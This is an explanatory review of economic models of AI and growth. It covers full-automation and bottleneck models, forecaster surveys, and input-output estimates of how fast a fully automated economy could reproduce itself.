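*Q* is the economy's total computing power, and *H* is the amount needed to replace the human workforce. People still contribute to output, but *H* stays fixed while *Q* grows, so output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If AI also does science, output grows 1 + 1/*β* times as fast as computing power. If *β* is 3, which matches the one-third estimate above, 30% annual growth in computing power would produce 40% annual growth in output.

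Restrepo concludes that AGI need not cause a growth explosion, since that would require an explosion in computing power. But he treats the growth of computing power as given. If a constant share of output went into building more of it, the version of his model in which AI does science would produce accelerating growth, much like Trammell and Korinek's. The disagreement is largely about how fast people and machines can build computing capacity. Restrepo also quotes higher figures for the brain, between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. Even the lowest of these would have ruled out 30% growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation at 2023 prices.

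The lowest numbers come from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The paper compares two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work and do research. In Agent World, AI agents can replace workers and researchers entirely, and can eventually help create more agents. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions about, for example, how many agents a given amount of computing could support.

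| | No further AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth, mean of simulations | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Average annual growth, median simulation | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| GDP in 2045, relative to Tool World (mean) | 0.97 | 1 | 3.55 |

A few extreme simulations raise the last figure. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be only about 1.7 times as large as Tool World by 2045. In about 2% of simulations, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World because agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

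Growth of 5.8% is well below the intermediate range, but it is an average over 20 years, starting with very few agents. Sytsma also assumes society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on computing each year, far less than GATE's planner would. In the simulations where agents came to make up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World's annual growth rate was at least 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. An economy could therefore stay below the intermediate range for most of two decades and then enter it suddenly.

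The effects are smaller still over shorter periods and with less automation. In the mildest of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

### Full automation as an assumption

None of these models shows that full automation will happen. Restrepo states full automation as a premise, and Sytsma builds it into Agent World by making AI and human labour perfect substitutes. In *GATE*, automation always reaches 100% of tasks if computing power grows enough. Even when the uncertainty setting is on and the planner believes progress might stall, the true path leads to full automation. The models can therefore show what would follow from full automation, but a forecast of explosive growth also needs an estimate of how likely full automation is.

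The assumption that machines can do all human work has the least support for physical work. GATE ranks tasks by how much computing they need and does not separate manual from cognitive ones. Restrepo supposes that computers can control whatever machinery a job requires, and treats energy and computing as a single bundle when necessary. An AI that could do every office job but not repair a water main would meet the usual definition of AGI but not the assumption in these models. Even a few bottleneck tasks that only people can do could slow growth considerably.

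Sytsma also assumes that AI agents are safe and work for human ends, and that the transition causes no unemployment crisis or political backlash. Some simplifications lower growth estimates instead. GATE's estimates are probably too low because Epoch AI holds all technology outside AI constant in the model. It does so partly because letting AI improve technology in general would often make output grow without limit, which would make the planner's calculations break down.

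Like the Stanford indicators, the data in Trammell and Korinek's revised survey give little sign that machines will soon be able to do all human work. Economic growth was not rising, and machines still complemented workers more than they replaced them. Trammell and Korinek add that a boom that began with automated research might come with very little warning.

### Why GDP might not show it

GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in each good and service, weighted by how much people spend on it. If robots doubled the supply of manufactured goods in a year, and those goods accounted for half of all spending, they would add 50 percentage points to GDP growth. But plentiful goods become cheap, and people might spend the savings on things they want from other people, such as childcare or live music. If manufactured goods fell to 5% of spending, the next doubling would add only 5 points.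 Binder measures physical output for this reason.

The effect has a limit, because GDP also counts investment. An economy that spent 20% of its income on new machines, and doubled the quantity it bought every year, would record about 20 percentage points of annual GDP growth from that alone. GDP would be most misleading if most spending went on human services and machines became so cheap that even building huge numbers of them cost little.

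Measurement errors could also hide some growth. Statistical agencies can be slow to include new products, and surveys designed for an economy growing at 2% might miss a short boom. Official figures also leave out much of the value of free services. Erdil and Besiroglu think these problems are modest. Revisions to American GDP figures show little systematic bias, and one study they cite found that including free online content would have added 0.03 percentage points to annual US growth between 1995 and 2014. But this evidence comes from slow-growing economies, and they accept that errors in either direction could be larger during rapid automation. They also argue that GDP is only a proxy for what people care about. Even if a preference for human services held GDP down, energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively.

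## Economic growth when some work still needs people

The models that predict explosive growth assume that machines can do every task. If some essential work still needs people, unlimited machine output everywhere else raises total output a great deal, but only up to a limit. A restaurant with free ingredients, robot cooks and two human waiters can serve only as many tables as the waiters can manage. Economists call such work a bottleneck task, or a weak link. How much these tasks limit total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When it is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit output.

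### How high the ceiling is

Suppose people do all of an economy's tasks, which matter equally, until machines take over a share *a* of them and do them in unlimited quantity. The people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones. Output then rises by at most a factor of

(1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − *s*))

where *s* is the elasticity of substitution. If *s* is 0.5 and machines take over half the tasks, the factor is 4. Output doubles because half the tasks no longer hold it back, and doubles again because twice as many people work on each of the others. If machines take over 90% of tasks, each effect is tenfold and output rises 100 times, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's example.

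| Share of tasks automated | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 18 times | 27 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 99% | 320 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

The last few tasks matter most. Going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies the ceiling by as much as going from nothing to 90%.

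The ceiling is this high only if people change jobs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), uses a version of the formula in which nobody does, and the gains are much smaller. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Unlimited automation of all cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of GDP, would add 18% at an elasticity of 0.3. In a later essay, Jones assumed that cognitive labour was half of all inputs and still found a gain of only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay.

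An elasticity of 0.2 gives that 19%, yet the table shows a 2.4-fold gain for the same elasticity and the same share of tasks. The only difference is that in the table, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and double the labour there. The real gain would probably fall between the two. A redundant accountant could become an electrician, but the training would take years, and the extra electricians would also need vans and tools.

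### How fast an economy could approach it

Such a ceiling is an intermediate level of impact, since even an economy that produced 100 times as much as today's could be far from the limits of physics. The growth rate along the way depends on how long the economy takes to reach the ceiling. A hundredfold gain over 20 years means growth of 26% a year, but over a century it means less than 5%. To average 20% a year, the lower edge of the intermediate range, an economy would have to grow a hundredfold within about 25 years or fourfold within about eight. Growth would then slow, and could drop below the intermediate range, unless machines took over more tasks.

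Growth would stay low after the climb only if the set of human tasks stopped shrinking. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines eventually take over every task, even though the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues that allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies the ceiling formula to AI research, where people always keep some tasks. Progress still accelerates without limit in 49% of its simulations, because the human share shrinks quickly enough and AI labour becomes cheap enough.

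### What machines did for growth after 1950

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer. Charles Jones suggests in the slides for his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure how much of the growth came from automation. They divide the work of American private business into tasks that people could in principle do, and estimate which of them machines were doing in each decade. The machines' share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They then imagine that the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while the machines kept improving at their actual rate. At least 87% of the later growth in productivity would have disappeared, because the two-thirds of the work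 still done by people would have held output back even as machines became extremely good at the other third.

People improved very little at the tasks they kept. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer. Machines improved at their own tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, so most of the benefit came from handing more tasks to machines. Their formula implies that if every machine now in use became infinitely productive, output would rise by only about 26%, because capital earns 42% of business income and labour would still limit the rest.

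The history of computing is consistent with this. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti shows that the share of American business income spent on computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it.

The estimate of which tasks machines did is less reliable. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each was at different dates, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation advanced at half the speed ChatGPT reported, the machines' lead over people in business as a whole shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the argument about where growth came from no longer holds.

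The elasticity is uncertain too. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour typically find a value around 0.5. The value for tasks should be lower, because those studies also count tasks switching from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March, and by July they used 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the work. With 90% of tasks automated, those revisions lower the ceiling from 100 times to 27 times and then to 18 times.

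### Projections for 2040 and 2060

To make projections, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output, and part of the extra output pays for research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, income per person in the March draft is about 3% above its old trend in 2040 and 13% above it in 2060. The January draft had 4% and 19%, and Jones's May slides show 4% and 15% for what appear to be the same years. These gains would be hard to notice in a single year's figures. Annual growth in the March draft reaches only 2.5% by 2075.

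Their other projection assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have done. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. In the May version it reaches 13% by 2040, which would double output in less than six years but is still below the intermediate range. If every task can eventually be automated, income in the March draft becomes mathematically infinite before 2060, so this kind of model also allows explosive growth once the last bottlenecks disappear.

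In the slow projection, if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth tends towards 19% a year, although the transition is very slow. If people permanently keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

Under the ceiling formula, growth depends heavily on how quickly the human share of tasks falls. Reducing that share from 19% to 3% at an elasticity of 0.3 would raise the ceiling about 14-fold. Spread over a century, a gain of that size would add 2.7% a year to output. Over ten years, it would add 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, even though people would still do some of the work.

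Critics have focused on the speed of automation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks. But companies also had that incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the historical rate of automation already reflects it. The objection is stronger if AI makes it much easier for companies to act on the incentive.

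Coey also points out that the model treats each task as the work of either a person or a machine. But an electrician guided by an AI through a headset might finish twice as many jobs in a day. If AI raised people's productivity at the bottleneck tasks, the ceiling would rise even if machines never took over those tasks. Coey suggests these ideas for a better model but has not built one, so the size of the effect is unknown.

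### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones also co-authored an Anthropic Institute paper with a much more dramatic result. Korinek, Jones and colleagues model the American economy up to 2030 in three scenarios that differ in how much cognitive work AI does, how widely people use it and how much it raises productivity. They set the elasticity at 0.5 and attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
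|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP growth | Less than half a point higher | In line with forecasts of about 1.5 extra points a year | 15% a year |
| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | Slightly lower | Lower | 11.5% lower |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | Slightly higher | Higher | 34% higher |
| Employment | Unemployment up 0.1 points | Cognitive employment down 4% | Nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed |

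In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages outside cognitive jobs rise sharply because physical work becomes the scarce part of production. Many people who lose office jobs are unemployed because they need time to move into physical work. Even with higher wages outside cognitive jobs, labour's share of total income falls from 60% to 45%.

Growth of 15% a year doubles output in five years, and the model reaches that rate without any improvement in robots. But Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave robotics out, and nothing in the scenario suggests that growth would stay that high once AI had taken over the available cognitive work. Faster research adds little by 2030, raising labour productivity by well under 1% in all three scenarios, because laboratories have physical bottlenecks of their own. Korinek and colleagues consider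 that figure a likely lower bound because the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

The extreme scenario differs from Jones's work with Tonetti mostly because automation happens faster. In Jones and Tonetti's slow projection, machines initially take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over nearly half of all cognitive work in a few years.

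Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks and how widely people would use it. Feeding the median answers into the model gave results close to the substantial scenario.

### What forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual US GDP growth. That is higher than the 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect.

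The respondents' 2.5% forecast allowed for continued AI progress. Economists on average gave a 61% chance to "moderate" or "rapid" progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost and with equal reliability. Research projects that now take years finish in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. For this scenario, the experts forecast growth of only about 4% a year, and the economists 3.5%. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline, or roughly ten million jobs.

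These numbers look low compared with the other expert panel's forecasts on the Technological Richter Scale. The two sets of answers are hard to reconcile, even though an invention can matter a great deal without showing up in growth figures, as the printing press did.

### Where 4% and 30% part ways

Full-automation models produce growth of 30% a year or more. Among people who build models, the gap between that and 4% comes mainly from doubt that full automation will happen, rather than from different economics. Jones and Tonetti's equations produce anything from 2.5% growth to an explosion, depending on how fast machines improve and whether any task still needs people. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, and thinks the Jones and Tonetti model would produce it if robots could do general physical work by about 2030. The elasticity between human and machine tasks would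 then stop mattering, because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy rather than human labor.

The survey respondents' answers are harder to explain this way, because the rapid scenario already assumes that AI is better than people at most tasks. If the economy grew by 4% a year from 2030 to 2050 instead of 2%, it would end up 47% larger. At an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling formula gives that result if machines take over only about 24% of tasks. If people kept only 10% of tasks and the economy reached its ceiling by 2050, growth would average about 18% a year.

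So the respondents must expect businesses to use only part of what AI could do, or believe in much tighter bottlenecks than Jones and Tonetti do. The questionnaire encouraged the first view by warning that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integration could delay the use of AI. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they expected different economic effects from very capable AI, and much less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. Those economic effects include how quickly AI is adopted, so a respondent who forecasts 4% may still accept the theory behind the 30% figure but think twenty years is too short for companies and governments to adopt AI as fully as the theory assumes.

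### Physical work as the bottleneck

Many of the tasks that people might keep longest are physical. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building, though a few are more social, such as negotiating a delicate business deal. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at any of these tasks that growth depends on, and says that software is no longer the main obstacle to using robots. If that forecast is twenty years too early, the slower growth projections become much more plausible.

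People usually expect physical work to be harder to automate because of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks that people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, often take far more computation than tasks they find difficult, such as chess. Evolution improved human movement and vision over millions of years but did nothing comparable for algebra.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, disputes Restrepo's conclusion that labour's share of income falls towards zero. Bara divides work into cognitive and physical tasks and supposes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22% a year, machines in Bara's example can do the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. During the eight decades in between,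 workers continue to receive about half of all income.

The length of that gap depends on computing growing slowly. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites figures showing that the computing power devoted to the leading AI models has recently doubled every six months. At that pace, a ten-million-fold difference would close in less than 12 years, and even doubling once a year would close it in 23 years. The starting point is also doubtful, because Bara appears to use an estimate of the world's AI computing capacity per second as the total for a year, which would make it about 30 million times too small. The example also includes only about 500,000 full-time workers, which is an error in the opposite direction. The example illustrates how a gap could arise, but its dates are not a forecast.

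Bara also considers physical tasks that no amount of computing could automate. Workers would then permanently keep a fixed share of income, contrary to Restrepo. Output in Bara's example would still grow at half the rate of computing power, or about 10% a year, because Bara sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at exactly 1, where physical work puts no ceiling on output. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same bottleneck would eventually bring growth down to the rate at which people got better at the physical work. Such tasks are therefore a stronger objection to Restrepo's prediction about wages than to fast growth, unless physical and cognitive work are poor substitutes. They probably are, since more planning can't replace the physical work of installing a boiler, for example.

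Growiec and colleagues treat partial automation as a stage between AI as a tool and AI that does everything. They suggest that a shortage of robots could help manual workers for a time at the expense of office workers, because physical work may take longer to automate than cognitive work. Once AI could do every task, they expect physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, to be the slowest-growing essential input. Manual workers would then keep their advantage only until factories built enough machines to replace them.

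## How fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself

Once machines can do every job, growth depends on how quickly they can build more machines and the factories, mines and power stations those machines need. In 2026, Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimated that speed in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using government records of what American industries buy and own. His estimate assumes no new technology beyond full automation. He gave a plainer account that August in an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers.

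### The balance behind the growth rate

Suppose an economy uses machinery only to make more machinery. Each dollar of machinery produces 90 cents of output a year. Production uses up 20 cents of that as inputs, and another 10 cents replaces worn-out machinery. If all of the remaining 60 cents becomes new machinery, the stock grows at its maximum continuous rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months.

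A real economy has to meet the same condition for every good at once:

output = inputs + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + consumption

If the economy grows at a rate *g*, its capital has to grow at that rate too, so the new capital it needs each year is *g* times the capital it already has. With many industries, the balance becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx* + *c*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the inputs an industry uses up, *D* the worn-out capital it must replace, and *B* the capital it must own. Consumption is *c*, and there is no foreign trade. The economy's self-reproduction rate is the largest growth rate *g* that any mix of industries can achieve when *c* is zero.

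The fastest rate at which an economy can reproduce itself is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes his version, which finds the highest multiple for which the economy can produce, for every good at once, at least that multiple of the amount production uses up. If this multiple is below 1, the economy shrinks.

The mix of industries matters because a shortage of one good holds back the others. Suppose each dollar invested in machine factories produces a dollar of machinery a year and uses 20 cents of electricity, while each dollar invested in power stations generates 40 cents of electricity a year. Factories and power stations are both made entirely of machinery, and nothing wears out. If 80% of the capital is in factories, they have only enough power to run at half capacity, and the economy grows at 40%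 a year. If half is in factories, half the electricity is wasted and growth is 50%. Growth is highest, at 67%, with two-thirds in factories and one-third in power stations, because the factories then run at full capacity and use all the electricity.

An economy that starts with a different mix can still reach that rate by changing what it builds. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* notes that, under fairly general conditions, the best long-run plan follows the path of fastest expansion after an initial adjustment. Economists call such results turnpike theorems, because a driver on a long journey does best to join the motorway early and leave it near the end.

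### What the American data show

In the 1930s, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 sectors from those tables and official figures on the equipment and buildings that industries own and how fast these wear out. It also counts public roads, water systems and power utilities, which raise the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. If labour were free and plants kept their current hours, this economy could grow at 0.61 a year. The rate rises to 0.85 at "emergency" utilisation, where plants run around the clock as in wartime but still stop for maintenance.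 If plants never stopped at all, it would be 1.38.

Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between the last two. He then adds the main costs one at a time, with these results at emergency utilisation:

| Costs included | Continuous rate | Growth in one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 134% | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 120% | 11 months |
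| Costlier extraction and energy as well | 0.70 | 101% | 12 months |
| Construction delays as well | 0.59 | 80% | 14 months |
| Consumption as well | 0.32 | 38% | 26 months |

Even the last row is above the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth, although these figures measure physical output rather than GDP.

In an economy growing at its maximum rate, construction would rise from today's 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Robot manufacturing and data centres would together make up only about 2%. Most of the capital would be in the same kind of heavy industry that exists now, so cheaper robots alone would not speed growth up much.

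The result does not seem to be specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation at current working hours for 18 rich countries, using coarser data. He set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data, and the other rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average was 0.54, the same as the US figure in that data.

### The price of replacing workers

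The central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes a robot body costs $30,000. Humanoid robots have usually cost far more, but manufacturers make them in small numbers, and their parts resemble those of a car. If human labour costs $30 an hour, a robot that worked all 8,760 hours in a year would do about $260,000 worth of work and pay for itself in six weeks.

The robot also needs computing power, as does every automated office job. Binder uses the same estimate of the brain's computing power as Erdil and Besiroglu and gets a similar price, about $14,000 for each brain's worth. This is based on an eight-chip server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. But people work only about 2,000 hours a year, while a server can run all the time, so one server replaces about 130 workers at roughly $3,300 each.

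*The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier analysis by Davidson and Hadshar, tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots would take around a year to double in number with current physical technology and abundant AI labour. The most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates initial growth from the return on buying a robot and concludes that the effective robot population might double in months.

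An economy can take longer to double than its first robots take to pay for themselves. The first robots would be very valuable because factories are short of workers. Once robots were plentiful, another one would add little without more machine tools and electricity. This is why making robots and computing free raises Binder's estimate of the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85.

Much more expensive machine labour would slow growth more than either costlier extraction or construction delays. If robot bodies cost $300,000 and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, growth at emergency utilisation would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and output would take 18 months to double instead of 11. Binder writes in the AI Frontiers essay that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect the growth rate, but his own figures show a drop of about two-fifths. That drop would not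 by itself prevent explosive growth.

### Minerals, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would use up the best deposits first, so each tonne of metal or barrel of oil would take more equipment to extract. *The AI Industrial Explosion* represents this by multiplying the capital that mining and drilling need. Doubling that capital lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70, and multiplying it by ten lowers the rate to 0.32. Almost all of the slowdown comes from oil and gas.

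Metals are a smaller problem because the most important one, iron, is abundant. Copper is scarcer, and the average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that this would take 1.4 times as much mining capital per tonne, rising to 3.3 times if the economy grew tenfold. Below an ore grade of about 0.1%, the copper is bound inside ordinary rock, and separating it could take hundreds of times as much energy. Before ore grades fell that far, manufacturers could switch most wiring to aluminium, which is bulkier but lighter and far more plentiful.

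Some rarer metals are harder to replace. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting the current supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. The reader acknowledged that users would cut back long before costs rose that high, but electronics would still need some gold.

Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold expansion would take more than the remaining supply. Factories can make oil substitutes from coal or natural gas, as another reader pointed out, but burning much more of either would severely damage the climate.

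The economy could instead run on electricity from other sources. At projected 2030 costs, Binder's growth rate before construction delays would be 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. He agreed with a reader that four hours of storage would not provide a reliable supply, so the solar figure is probably too high, though cheaper designs could raise it again.

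These rates are well below the 0.70 in the main table, even though Binder presents that step as covering the replacement of fossil fuels. Applying his delays to the solar rate of 0.45 would reduce it to about 0.40, and allowing for consumption as he does would reduce it to about 0.20. This is equivalent to growth of 22% a year, barely inside the intermediate range. An economy that gave up fossil fuels early could therefore grow much more slowly than in the central estimate, at least until it improved its energy technology.

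No energy source could support this kind of growth forever. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) argue in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that AI could raise growth in electricity use from 3% to 15% a year, which would exhaust all the energy available on Earth in decades rather than thousands of years. Energy use would grow a thousandfold in about 50 years at 15% a year, or in ten years if it doubled every year. These limits affect how long an industrial explosion could last, but they are too distant to stop the first few doublings.

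### Construction delays

A half-built factory produces nothing. Delays hardly matter to an economy that grows by 2% a year, but they are expensive when output could double in ten months. In the machinery economy described earlier, suppose that new machinery takes *T* years to start working. The growth rate then has to satisfy

*g* = 0.6 × *e*^(−*gT*)

because today's additions come from the smaller economy of *T* years ago. A delay of six months lowers growth from 0.6 to 0.47 a year, and a delay of two years lowers it to 0.32. Delays also partly limit their own effect, since a slower economy loses less by waiting.

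The main estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings and other structures. A six-month average delay means about a year of construction, because builders keep adding materials until just before a project is finished. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. If the average delay for structures were two years, with projects lasting about four, the growth rate would still be 0.48 a year before allowing for costlier extraction.

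Binder later gave each industry its own delay, including the long time chip factories need before they work properly. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, this more detailed method gives a rate of 0.68, compared with 0.63 from the simpler method on the same basis. The detailed method assumes AI eliminates permit delays and matches the fastest construction anyone has achieved, so it supports the simpler calculation only if the automated economy can build quickly.

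### Consumption and saving

People would probably want to enjoy some of the new wealth. A standard way to estimate how much an economy should reinvest is the Ramsey formula:

*g* = (*r* − *ρ*) / *η*

Here *r* is the self-reproduction rate, *ρ* measures how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *ρ* were zero and *η* were 1, it would be best to reinvest everything. The reduction from 0.59 to 0.32 in *The AI Industrial Explosion* corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.1, an *η* of about 1.5, and reinvestment of a little over half of net output. An *η* of 2, at the top of the usual range of estimates, would lower growth to about 0.25.

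In his essay, Binder gives a faster doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Growth at half the 0.79 or 0.85 rate would give roughly the same result. Half of the 0.59 rate, which accounts for delays and costlier extraction, would give a doubling time of 28 months.

Either way, saving would have to rise a great deal. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder argues that people invest so little largely because extra factories would have no workers. If machines supplied the labour, investment would earn much higher returns, and competition would push countries and companies to invest more. Suppose two countries started out equal, and one reinvested everything and grew at 0.8 a year while the other reinvested half. After two years, the first would produce twice as much as the second.

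Some readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* were unconvinced, and one asked who would buy a car every other day. Most of the output on the maximum-growth path would be machines and factories, so the main buyers would be other producers, but someone would still have to want the expansion. Another reader suggested that the motive could be an arms race or an effort to remake the world to fit an ideology. The first reader replied that these were special circumstances, not a normal extension of the current economy. Ordinary consumers might well choose slower growth once their homes were full, although Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standards would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output that doubled every 26 months would grow tenfold in about seven years.

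### Getting there from today's economy

The United States has too many shops and offices, and too few machine tools, to grow at its maximum rate straight away. Binder modelled the transition with the 2017 tables, grouped into 71 sectors. A planner in the model chooses how to divide each industry's output between consumption and new capacity. The planner first expands machinery and metals, which can grow quickly because they are a small part of today's economy.

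Electricity generation would grow more slowly because it is already a large industry and every extra unit of output takes a lot of capital. Binder finds that its first doubling after full automation would take about four years, and its second about two more. Without construction delays, the first doubling would take about 2.4 years. With 30% of output going to investment and a one-year delay for all new capital, it would take nearly seven.

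A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, just below the intermediate range. The economy would enter that range during the next doubling, after its mix of industries had changed. For the first few years, someone who tracked only total energy production could miss how much had changed, even as robot production rose from almost nothing to tens of millions of machines.

The boom might also feel unlike automation at first. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so prices of physical goods would rise and idle factories would reopen. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

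Reducing outside investment in a fully automated sector would delay the transition less than proportionally. Suppose the sector starts from nothing and reinvests all its output, which by itself would grow its capital at a rate of 0.59 a year. Suppose also that it needs capital worth three times the rest of the economy's annual output to match that output. If it receives 13% of the rest of the economy's output every year, it will reach that point in about four and a half years. If it receives only 0.1%, it will take just under 13 years. Cutting the outside investment by a factor of 130 makes the process less than three times as long because most of the growth comes from what the sector builds for itself.

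But the sector needs outside money until it can pay for its own expansion. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point where savings from the income of machines and artificial labour cover all the investment needed to continue automating. Human labour still matters before then, partly because savings from wages can help pay for the machines, so automation could reduce one of its own sources of finance if it cut wages early. Owners of capital might make up the difference, since they would be getting richer and have excellent investments available. Binder's planner avoids the problem by assigning resources directly.

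### Fixed recipes and hidden bottlenecks

Input-output tables hold the inputs for each product in fixed proportions, so a tonne of steel always takes the same amounts of equipment and electricity. Companies chose those proportions when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. They would choose differently in an automated economy, so assuming fixed proportions probably makes the central estimate too slow.

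The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems, would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 before allowing for depletion or consumption. Binder is more confident about this change than about the others he considers. Companies could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage when the economy doubles every year. And they could return to older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery, which would be a good trade if robots were cheap.

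With all such changes, Binder reaches the doubling time of four to eight months mentioned earlier, before accounting for consumption. That estimate extrapolates from evidence on small changes in wages and equipment to very large ones, and he has not recalculated the effects of depletion for the new recipes. It is therefore better evidence that changing recipes could shorten the doubling time than that output would double every few months.

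The tables also assume that doubling every input doubles output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises earlier forecasts for similarly assuming that output rises in proportion to capital, without diminishing returns. Once machines do all the work, land and natural resources are the only inputs that cannot be duplicated, so the criticism depends mostly on depletion and on whether full automation is possible.

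Averages over large sectors could hide a crucial machine that is very hard to make, such as the machines that print advanced chips. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, only one company, ASML, makes them, at about $300 million each. Chip factories also have to run real wafers to find out why some chips fail, and better analysis can't replace those tests.

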